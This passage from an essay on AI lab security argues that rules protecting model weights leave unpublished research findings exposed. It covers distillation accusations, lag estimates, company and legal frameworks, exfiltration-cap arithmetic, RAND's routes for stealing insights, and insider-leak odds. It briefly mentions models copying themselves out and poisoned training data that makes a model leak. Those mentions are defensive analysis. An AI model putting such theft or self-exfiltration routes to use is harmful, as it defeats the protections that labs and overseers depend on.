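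DeepSeek took only four months, but it had help. The release of o1 had already shown that long reasoning worked, so rivals knew where to look. DeepSeek may also have had o1's answers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect model outputs. In September, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The accusations concern the models' answers, whereas ordinary theft would involve research files, as in the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer mentioned in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

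DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, became famous for its cheap training, but ordinary gains in efficiency could explain most of the saving without a stolen secret. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took 2.1 × 10^25, or 6.4 times as many. If efficiency tripled every year, GPT-4 would have taken 6.8 times as many operations as an equally good model trained 21 months later. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did beat that trend. The American agencies instead say that distillation let DeepSeek understate the cost. Distillation would not change the number of operations in the final run, though it might explain part of the model's quality.

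More recent followers have saved more compute. On Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 three months later, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it in less than six months, with about an eleventh of the compute. The average efficiency gain of threefold a year would explain a factor of only 1.3 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The rest could come from distillation, the followers' own discoveries, theft, or less economical training by the leaders. Some of it could also be estimation error, since Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

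Current estimates of the lag between the best closed and best open models run from four to eight months. Epoch AI's average for general ability was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Its newest figure, from October 2026, is six to seven months, but covers only cybersecurity. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones.

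When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models in one ranking of front-end coding. But British and American government testers then set it a simulated attack on a company network, and it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This unevenness could be a result of distillation, which works best for abilities that the copied model shows freely to its users.

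The lag between models can differ from the time a finding stays secret. Distillation shortens the measured lag without anyone rediscovering the method. The measurement also starts when a company releases a model, which may be months after the discovery. And it covers only advances that affected a product, so it gives little idea how long rivals would take to find a training trick that leaves no visible trace. These are reasons to think well-kept findings stay secret for longer than four to eight months. But the lag can also overstate how long a finding stays secret, because a rival may already know the method and still have a weaker model because it has fewer chips.

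tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic talent, data and computing, and those that depend on the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. Recent events give some idea of how much distillation contributes. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but did not, and a person familiar with the matter told reporters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This is one anonymous account, and new limits on chips could delay the model further. If it is right, American companies are closing a cheap route to their models' abilities, and stealing the methods behind them becomes more attractive.

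### Which effect of faster research is larger

Faster research makes a stolen finding obsolete sooner, but it also makes each month of secret work more valuable. If efficiency triples every year, a month's lead is an efficiency advantage of about 10%, since 3^(1/12) is about 1.10, and if efficiency grows ninefold, the advantage is about 20%.

Suppose that efficiency triples every year and that a thief is a pure follower, which learns each of the victim's findings six months late through publication, distillation or its own work. If the thief steals everything the victim knows, it immediately multiplies its efficiency by √3, or about 1.73. A month later it would have learned a sixth of the stolen findings anyway, and after six months the advantage is gone. In the earlier five-case example, the thief that stole one set of findings did better because its own researchers kept building on them.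 This calculation therefore underestimates the advantage for a thief with good researchers.

The total benefit can be expressed as extra months of the thief's own computing. If g is the monthly growth rate (the natural logarithm of yearly growth, divided by 12) and L is the follower's delay in months, the benefit is:

(e^(gL) − 1) ÷ g − L

If a thief needs a month to put the findings to use, L is one month shorter. The table compares the starting case with three cases in which research is twice as fast.

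| Yearly growth in efficiency | Follower's delay | Jump on the day of the theft | Benefit if used at once | Benefit if use takes a month to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6 months | 1.7× | 2.0 months of computing | 1.3 |
| 9× | 3 months | 1.7× | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 9× | 4 months | 2.1× | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 9× | 6 months | 3× | 4.9 | 3.2 |

If followers speed up as much as the leader and their delay halves to three months, the findings' shorter useful life outweighs the faster pace, and the theft is worth half as much. If the delay stays at six months, the theft is worth about two and a half times as much. The two effects roughly cancel when the delay falls to four months. The delay matters so much because it determines both how much there is to steal and how long it stays useful. Doubling the delay more than quadruples the benefit, while doubling the pace only somewhat more than doubles it.

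The evidence on delays is mixed. Epoch AI's average delay for general ability rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, which would favour the thief. The middle of the British range fell from eight months to five and a half, which would almost exactly cancel a doubling in the pace of research. Neither series separates distillation from discovery, so both are rough guides.

A trick that saves 10% of training compute saves 10% however fast the field moves, so halving its shelf life halves its value. Faster research can make a laboratory's whole stock of unpublished findings more valuable while each one expires sooner, which is a reason to put expiry dates on labels. Faster research also puts a slow thief at a greater disadvantage. When the delay is three months, a thief who needs a month to apply the findings loses more than half of the benefit, and one who must first finish a three-month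 training run gets nothing.

### The thief who needs only the findings

Findings alone are enough for a well-funded laboratory that is a few months behind the victim. Such a laboratory has its own data and engineers, and perhaps a tenth as many chips as the victim, enough for at least one large training run. It can use its own models to work out missing details, and it can change its training methods within weeks. It would gain little from the victim's weights if they were only one step ahead of its own. It would gain most from methods that outsiders can't see in a product and that the victim could prove only in large runs, especially if the laboratory could no longer distil the victim's models.

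A state could assemble a laboratory able to use stolen findings, and some companies already have the resources to do so. A criminal group or a disgruntled employee usually would not have those resources, but either could sell the findings to someone who did.

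## Whether security rules written for weights cover findings

The people who wrote today's AI security rules were mostly concerned about someone stealing a finished model, removing its safeguards and misusing it. Their rules set out how capable a model must become before it needs stronger protection, and then protect that model's weights. A rival laboratory with its own chips would have good reason to steal findings rather than weights. Trade-secret law, which is much older, does cover findings, but it mainly lets a company sue after a theft.

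### Company policies

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy based on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. All three policies include thresholds for AI that can do AI research.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets two thresholds, "acceleration" and "automation". A model reaches the first once Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second once it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. The level numbers come from RAND's security levels for weights, but Google adopts only the goal of each level and chooses its own measures.

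When a model reaches either threshold, Google considers further development acceptable if it has applied security "to the model weights" at the recommended level. Even for weights, the framework leaves Google considerable discretion, since it may also decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google adds that the level 4 recommendation would work only if the whole field adopted it.

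The framework has no recommendation for findings. Level 3 may include measures to prevent "data exfiltration", which could cover research files, but Google presents them as a way to secure a model. Google stops at level 3 for the acceleration threshold because it expects faster progress to come from models built into workflows. The weights alone would then matter less to a thief, and very costly security for them would be hard to justify. This argument is sensible for weights, but a workflow that speeds up research is itself a finding. If much of the value lies in the workflow, the same argument is a reason to protect it.

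Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a research threshold for AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, and it would consider the threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

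Doubled progress means that two years' worth of progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

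At this threshold, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's level 4, so that even state-backed groups could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but does not promise to follow it alone. It does promise to work on unusually ambitious security projects and to keep central logs of all critical AI development. The policy also recommends strong internal compartments and monitoring, up to and including the chief executive, but these are meant to stop insiders from misusing or altering the models. The policy mentions training methods mainly as something Anthropic may redact from its published risk reports.

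The policy was stricter before February 2026, but its scope was no broader. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required protection against non-state thieves once a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and against at least state-level thieves once it dramatically accelerated AI progress. It defined security standards as measures to protect models, "particularly their weights and associated systems". A May 2025 revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the lower standard had to stop. The February 2026 rewrite turned the stronger requirements into recommendations for the industry and kept the emphasis on weights.

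Anthropic's plans for protecting findings appear outside its main safety policy. The security plans it published in October 2024 included clearance levels and role-based permissions for sensitive material, "including training techniques and hyperparameters". (Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the weights.) The company also planned to monitor access to both weights and "high value IP". These plans were not binding, and their strictest controls, such as requiring several people to approve temporary access, applied only to weights. But they show that a company can protect findings without mentioning them in its main safety policy, so the policy is an incomplete guide to what the company does.

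OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bases its security requirements on a model's ability and sets no separate threshold for findings. A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then requires general security controls, including layered defences and limited access. These would protect research notes if OpenAI applied them to the systems that store the notes. At the "Critical" threshold, fully automated research, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that threshold is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

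### Laws on the largest models

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 55 requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that many, so every current leading model is well above the threshold.

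The EU AI Act mentions findings only briefly, in Recital 115, which is part of the explanatory text before the articles. The recital suggests that developers could protect a model by securing its weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. A regulator could cite it to argue that protecting a model adequately requires protecting its algorithms. But a recital creates no duty by itself, and this one treats securing algorithms as a way to protect the model, so it would be hard to apply to a training technique that no released model uses yet. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, and most findings come from such work.

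A voluntary code of practice, signed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the details. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and protect the model throughout its life. The recommended measures centre on unreleased model parameters (weights) and cover both theft by people and a model copying itself out. The duty ends when the company publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. Gardhouse and colleagues say the code makes extensive cybersecurity demands, more than the Act does, but these demands still concern the model.

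California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework. Among other things, it must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The list of incidents doesn't include the theft of a training method. SB 53 does mention trade secrets, but to let developers remove them from what they publish.

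### Export controls

Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad, and under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. These controls could therefore apply to findings more naturally than cybersecurity rules do, but American controls on AI have focused on chips and models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a licence requirement for the weights of the most capable closed models, and that May it announced that it would withdraw the broader rule containing this requirement. Unpublished know-how can qualify as "technology" under the export regulations, but the control list covers specific items, and a general method for training language models usually matches none of them. Companies can generally share such a method without a licence, except with embargoed countries and certain prohibited users.

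In June 2026 the department acted more directly. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order can take effect for a model within days. Applying one to findings would be much harder, because the company would first have to work out which notes, logs and conversations contain something a foreign colleague is not allowed to know.

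China's draft comes closer to covering findings. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, so it would separate secret methods from published ones, a distinction that is unnecessary in rules about weights. Because the draft controls technologies, a method for building a listed system could need a licence even if no model leaves the country.

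Neither country's controls require a company to guard its findings well. They forbid the company and its staff to hand over certain things without a licence, but that is unlikely to stop a spy who breaks into the company's servers.

### Trade-secret law and machine-made findings

Trade-secret law covers findings of every kind, regardless of how capable any model is. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects scientific, technical and business information in any form if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. European and Chinese law apply similar tests.

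Failed experiments fit trade secret law better than they fit RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American state trade secret laws, gives long and expensive research proving that a process will not work as an example of what can be protected. The thirty-seven orderings of training data that did not help would qualify by that reasoning, provided the company had kept them secret.

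"Reasonable" protection can be much weaker than security against a state. In 1970, after photographers flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant to record its layout, an American appeals court held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the construction site to keep its rights. In a 1991 case about drawings of printing-press parts, another appeals court said that what is reasonable depends on costs and benefits, since every extra precaution costs money and slows down work. Courts typically look for confidentiality agreements, restricted access and clear labels. A company could satisfy a judge with measures like these and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

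Machine-made findings probably qualify as trade secrets. American appeals courts held in 2022 that the inventor on a patent must be human, and in 2025 that the author of a copyrighted work must be. The definition of a trade secret requires an owner but doesn't mention an inventor or author. The company that runs the agents can be that owner, just as it can own a customer list compiled by a program. Secrecy is therefore more attractive for automated research than it used to be, because if no person contributed enough to count as an inventor, the company cannot patent the discovery and must either keep it secret or let everyone use it.

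The tests for trade secrets are still harder to pass when agents do the work. A company must be able to identify what it claims as secret, and in California it must do so with reasonable particularity before it can demand documents from the other side. A company with millions of pages of agent notes that nobody has read may not know which secrets it owns. It may also struggle to show reasonable measures if every agent can load every other agent's memory, or if staff paste results into outside tools. Agents can't sign confidentiality agreements as employees do, so the company has to rely on technical limits on what they can read.

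Trade-secret law may not protect a finding that is "readily ascertainable". If a competitor could give the same question to its own agents and get the answer the same day, a court might decide that the finding never qualified as a trade secret, though how courts will treat this is unsettled. Even if the finding does qualify, the competitor may lawfully rediscover it, because trade-secret law permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. The owner would have to prove that the competitor copied it.

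The law also punishes theft more readily than it prevents it. A court can order a rival to stop using a stolen method and pay damages, and American prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they did against the former Google engineer mentioned earlier. That may deter an employee or a company with American customers, but it has little effect on a foreign laboratory that never has to answer in an American court. Trade-secret law also doesn't require a company to protect its findings. A company that fails to do so only loses the right to sue if they are stolen.

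### The rules side by side

| Rule | What triggers protection | What it protects | Are findings covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Use of a model has substantially sped up AI progress (level 3), or a model can automate any AI research team (level 4) | Model weights | Not named |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Models could replace all its researchers, or AI progress doubles | Weights, and access to models | Named mainly as a reason to redact reports |
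| Anthropic's 2024 security plans | Preparation for its stricter security standard | Weights, training techniques, hyperparameters, other valuable research | Yes, but the plans were not binding |
| OpenAI's framework | A model is as useful as a mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Models that reach the threshold, through general controls | No separate protection |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | The model and its physical infrastructure | A recital mentions algorithms |
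| EU code of practice | The same | Mainly unreleased weights | Only through general security measures |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Unreleased weights | Named only so that developers can redact trade secrets |
| US export controls | A technology is on the control list, or the government issues an order | Listed items, and two models in the June 2026 order | Most AI training methods are not listed |
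| China's draft controls | A technology is among the 23 listed | Listed AI technologies | Yes, if unpublished and within a listed technology |
| Trade-secret law | Secrecy, economic value and reasonable precautions | Any information that meets the tests | Yes, mainly after a theft |

### Findings that exist before the trigger

Google's acceleration threshold shows why a trigger based on models comes late for findings. A model reaches the threshold only after progress has sped up. By then, the company has already stored the discoveries that caused the speedup under whatever security it had at the time. In October, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, so by its own assessment it had not crossed the threshold, even though agents were already automating parts of the research.

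The size of the gap can be calculated from Anthropic's definition. Suppose that agents raise a company's yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, while its computing power still grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 27-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. Because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, progress is one and a half times as fast as usual, which is short of the required doubling. Doubling the rate would take 81-fold growth in effective compute (9 squared), so with the same growth in computing power, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold. The company could therefore develop methods in a year that make each of its chips do the work of nine and still be below the threshold.

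The example assumes that Anthropic's other test, about replacing all its researchers, is also not met. That seems true of this summer. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI made Anthropic's internal research significantly faster in August, but that the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, without identifying which part. Whichever part it was, Anthropic's agents had been producing findings for many months by then.

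METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objects in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report does not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before research is fully automated. METR's concern is the danger from the models, but unprotected findings would pile up during the same period.

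The companies try to act before models reach their thresholds. Google sets alert levels to warn it when a model is getting close, and Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier thresholds with milder safeguards might be sensible. In the October update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers full automation or dramatic acceleration of research plausible as soon as early 2027. It also sets a target of 1 July 2027 for broadly hardening its systems against attacks on "our model weights, model training, etc." Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time the threshold is reached, but by its own dates the hardening could finish some months afterward. The phrase "model training" might cover training methods, or only tampering with a training run.

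### Aschenbrenner's timing argument

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that laboratories needed security fit for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) years earlier for their algorithmic secrets than for their weights. He thought GPT-4's weights would be of little use to China without the methods used to build the model, and would soon be out of date. But laboratories, he argued, were already inventing the methods that would produce far more capable systems around 2027, so a spy who stole those methods in 2024 could later use them to build such systems.

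Aschenbrenner estimated that a lead in methods, if kept secret, was worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, so their methods would increasingly diverge from everyone else's. He estimated that export controls on chips raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold, while leaked secrets gave away a similar advantage for free. Securing the weights was also urgent, because the necessary data centres and hardware would take years to develop.

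Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would be central to the next paradigm, as both o1 and DeepSeek's R1 depended on it. But the lead he expected looks much too large. Recent estimates put American laboratories four to eight months ahead. If efficiency triples each year, that lead is worth between 1.4 and 2.1 times as much computing power, and if it grows tenfold each year, between 2.2 and 4.6 times. A tenfold advantage would take a lead of two years at the first rate and one year at the second. Well-kept findings may stay secret longer than these lags suggest, but they would have to stay secret much longer to give a tenfold advantage at the slower rate.

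How long a finding stays secret matters even more to the claim about timing. If rivals discover a method themselves within a year, a spy's theft of it in 2024 makes little difference to the balance of power in 2027. R1 appeared seven months after the essays, and its developers published the main method. Findings need strong security years before weights do only if the important findings stay secret for years. For findings that stay secret for six months, the security has to be ready about six months before the models that use them.

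A narrower version of the argument still holds despite this objection. A method always exists before the weights it helps to train, so if both are worth protecting, the method needs protection sooner. Good security for findings also takes time to set up, because a company has to vet people, reorganise its files and change how its researchers work. RAND's team advises companies that may need the highest insight levels to start on the slowest parts now.

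### Findings that outlast the model and sit on other systems

A company that finds a better order for its training data will use it again in later models. The EU code requires the company to protect each model's weights until it publishes or deletes them. If the company retires the first model trained with the new order and securely erases its weights, its duty to protect that model ends, but the data order is still in the code, the logs and the agents' memories, and is still worth stealing. With the next model, the company takes on a new duty to protect that model's weights.

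Rules about storage are harder to apply to findings. RAND's weight level 2 keeps weights only on servers, which removes every attack that depends on copying them from a laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the earlier RAND report could describe the five settings in which weights need protection, such as training and internal use, because weights are files with known locations. They gave up that approach for insights and think that isolating insights completely may be infeasible. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed, which could have happened even if the weights were perfectly secure. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* includes this case among the breaches that have worried American lawmakers.

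Anthropic's current projects show how a security measure can protect weights more than findings. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated research environments and plans to soon isolate some systems that run its models. This would make the weights much harder to copy. But text still has to leave an isolated system for anyone to use the model, and when the user is a researcher, that text may be a finding. The planned central records of AI development should make it easier to notice an insider collecting secrets, but they would also gather a large share of the company's research in one place.

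Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act for "artifact-centric" regulation, which treats a model or system as a bounded object whose risks stay fairly stable after release. They argue that rules built around discrete models will probably miss risks that arise once agents are acting in the world. Research agents add a further problem that they do not discuss. A research agent's output can be as valuable as the agent, and once someone saves that output to a file, it exists separately from the model or system being regulated.

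### The case for rules about weights

Defenders of the present rules can fairly answer that the rules were written mainly to prevent misuse, since most of the thresholds concern risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Google wants to secure weights at these thresholds because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Apart from cheap post-training methods, findings alone are much less useful for misuse, so rules against misuse are right to put weights first.

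This answer does not work for the research thresholds. Google recommends level 3 there because someone who stole the model could develop more powerful ones faster. Stolen findings also speed up that development, and in the earlier five-case comparison they helped about as much as stolen weights. A rule that protects weights for this reason but leaves out findings addresses only part of the harm.

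RAND's insight security starts from weight security and adds to it, so a company that follows a weight rule already has some of the protection its findings need. How much depends on the measures it chose. Google's enhanced version of level 2 includes teams that look for insider threats, background checks for people with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response, all of which can protect findings if the company applies them across its research staff. Other measures, such as requiring several people to approve access to the weights or planting fake weights to catch an intruder, do almost nothing to protect a research note in a shared folder. Two companies could therefore both claim RAND's level 3 for weights and differ enormously in how well they guard their findings.

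A third, practical defence is that an inspector can count the copies of a weight file and check who has opened it, but cannot do the same for findings. A law that required companies to protect "all valuable know-how" would either be too vague to enforce or push them to lock up everything. Companies also have their own reasons to keep their methods from competitors. Aschenbrenner doubts that this is enough, because a security measure that slows research by 10% may make one company fall behind its competitors, while the whole country benefits from keeping the secret. That is a reason for some public rule, but the rule would still be hard to write.

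The simplest improvement would change only the research thresholds, not the misuse thresholds. A company could extend the research thresholds to the unpublished methods and experiment records its research agents produce, and choose the level of protection separately, as RAND allows. The trigger would have to be how the company uses its agents, because testing its best model's capabilities comes too late. Anthropic's policy already has a similar trigger. Its risk reports must cover an internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it has never released the model. That use could also trigger protection for the model's discoveries.

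## How findings leak, and why limits that protect weights do not stop them

A company can make its weights much harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them, because the weights are an enormous file and the limit makes copying it out very slow. The same limit does almost nothing to protect findings, because they are tiny and many leave in somebody's memory or in a conversation, without passing through a server.

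### Two terabytes and one kilobyte

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, estimates that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes of data to steal a leading model's weights and about 1 kilobyte to steal a month's key findings. Dean describes this as a difference of around a million times, but these figures differ by a factor of two billion.

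A much bulkier finding, such as a custom training pipeline, would be a millionth of the size of the weights if it had 50,000 lines of code. At 40 bytes a line, that comes to 2 megabytes.

Suppose that a company lets 1 gigabyte a day leave the machines on which its researchers use an unreleased model. That is about 170 million words, or 170,000 words a day for each of 1,000 researchers, so the cap would rarely interfere with their work. A company that served customers from the same machines would need a much higher cap. A thief who used the whole allowance every day would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy 2 terabytes of weights, and by then the model would be obsolete. Even if the thief first shrank the file by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, copying it would take 500 days.

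The kilobyte of findings, about 170 words, uses a millionth of one day's allowance, and the whole training pipeline uses only a five-hundredth. Lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem. To delay 1 kilobyte by 2,000 days, the cap would have to be half a byte a day, which is too low for researchers to get even one word a day out of the model.

Interrupting a theft also protects weights much more than findings, because a thief can use whatever findings they already have, even if they have only a tenth of the total. A thief who loses access to the weights after two months has 3% of the file, which will not run.

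A cap on outgoing data helps against a thief who cannot tell which findings matter. If a month of agents' code and logs came to 100 gigabytes, copying everything at 1 gigabyte a day would take 100 days. But agents also write summaries of their results so that researchers don't have to read the logs, and a thief could take those instead.

### A measure of how well a company keeps its secrets

Dean uses these sizes to define good security for findings. A company is secure against a given class of attacker if there is a 95% chance that the attacker gets no more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes from the past month. The equivalent standard for weights is a 95% chance that the attacker fails to steal them within two months. Dean borrows RAND's classes of attacker, but RAND's own levels don't include such a figure.

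Having a number is useful, but this one allows a lot to leak. The invented discovery about the order of training data fits in 200 characters, so a company could lose five findings of that length every month, including its best, and still meet the standard. The 95% also applies only to a single attempt. If an attacker makes one independent attempt each month, the chance that all twelve fail in a year is 0.95^12, or 54%.

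It would also be hard to check whether a company meets the standard. That would require ranking each month's findings and noticing a leak of 170 words. With weights, a company can at least monitor a known file for large transfers.

In April 2025, Dean thought a fairly amateurish attempt, such as a small bribe or a targeted phishing email, might be enough to steal important insights from a leading American company. Dean expected such companies to need until 2028, and a lot of government help, to protect their findings against the most capable states.

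### RAND's 44 routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to list the ways an attacker might get hold of an insight. They consulted 20 experts. Ten spent two days at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

The final list has 44 routes in nine groups. RAND's earlier study of weights supplied 38 of them, and six are new.

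| Group | Number of routes | New for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code on the company's machines | 3 | None |
| Misusing someone's login | 3 | None |
| Breaking the system that controls access | 2 | None |
| Getting around that system, for example through a forgotten copy | 2 | None |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Poisoned training data that later makes a model leak |
| Human sources | 7 | Former employees; drawing out secrets in conversation |
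| Unexpected access to data or networks, including surveillance | 9 | Surveillance from outside the building; surveillance from inside it |
| Physical access to devices and buildings | 9 | Reading over someone's shoulder |
| Suppliers of software, equipment and services | 4 | None |

Five of the six new routes don't have to use the company's network. A limit on outgoing data can't stop a former employee from remembering how a method works or a visitor from reading a whiteboard. Some of the older routes also become more important. Seeing an employee's screen is at most one step in a much more complicated operation to steal weights, but it may be enough to steal findings.

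The experts rated human sources as the top concern. Employees can accidentally reveal secrets in casual conversation or a conference talk, and technical controls alone cannot prevent that. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know what their employer considers secret, especially when an agent made the discovery and nobody has told them it is sensitive.

Some routes were feasible for every class of attacker, even an amateur with $1,000. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, tricking staff, and tampering with the free software that AI developers build on. RAND's researchers attribute this mainly to defenders' mistakes, since the attacks need little skill.

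These ratings are expert judgements and do not measure how often each kind of leak happens. The panel was mostly security specialists. Three of the 20 experts had a background in human intelligence, and only one was an AI researcher. But the experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence were among the main risks, so the concern about human sources was not limited to the three with that background.

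They disagreed much more about electronic and acoustic eavesdropping. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced defences against it were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought the defences were essential against states. Both groups may be right about the attackers they know best. A criminal gang has cheaper ways to get a company's secrets, whereas an intelligence service may already have the equipment and staff to eavesdrop.

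### The chance that nobody is leaking

Human sources are hard to guard against partly because many people know the findings. Dean estimated that in early 2025 about 1,000 employees of a leading American company had fairly broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce some of them from memory. Dean expected the number to be about 2,000 through 2026.

Dean also assumed that about 0.5% of these people were compromised, meaning they leaked secrets to the other side as spies or under coercion. This roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each person is independently compromised with probability p, the chance that none of n people is compromised is (1 − p)^n. The table also includes a rate of 1%, which Dean expected the share to reach in 2026.

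| People with access | Chance that none is compromised, at 0.5% each | At 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 200 | 37% | 13% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 helps a lot, but it still leaves a 39% chance that at least one of them is leaking. Everyone Dean counts as having access can see more than a tenth of the month's top 20 kilobytes, so a single leaker could release more than 2 kilobytes, over twice what Dean's standard permits. To have a 95% chance of having no leaker, a company could give only about ten people such access, even if it had blocked every other route.

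Spies may not be independent of each other, as the 0.7% figure assumes, because a spy may recruit a colleague or help another spy get hired. For the same average number of spies, this clustering makes a company more likely to have none. If spies always came in pairs, 1,000 people would make up 500 pairs. If each pair had a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the average number of spies would still be five, but the chance of having none would rise from 0.7% to 8%.

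The rate would probably also change as the group shrank. A company can investigate 100 people more thoroughly than 1,000, but a foreign intelligence service can concentrate its efforts on them too. Dean assumed that these effects would roughly cancel out. The Manhattan Project is a single wartime example from the 1940s, so the table is better for comparing group sizes than for estimating how many spies a particular company has.

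Dean thought that about 1,000 employees of a leading company also worked with model weights every day, so the company was just as likely to have a spy among them. But that spy would still have to get 2 terabytes past the limit on outgoing data. An employee who has learned a finding can remember it and take it to a new employer without being a spy.

### Routes that research agents add

Nobody can bribe an agent, and a company that uses agents for most of its research can share its secrets with fewer people. Dean expected automation to help companies do this. But agents also add ways for findings to leak that have little to do with how many people are supposed to know them.

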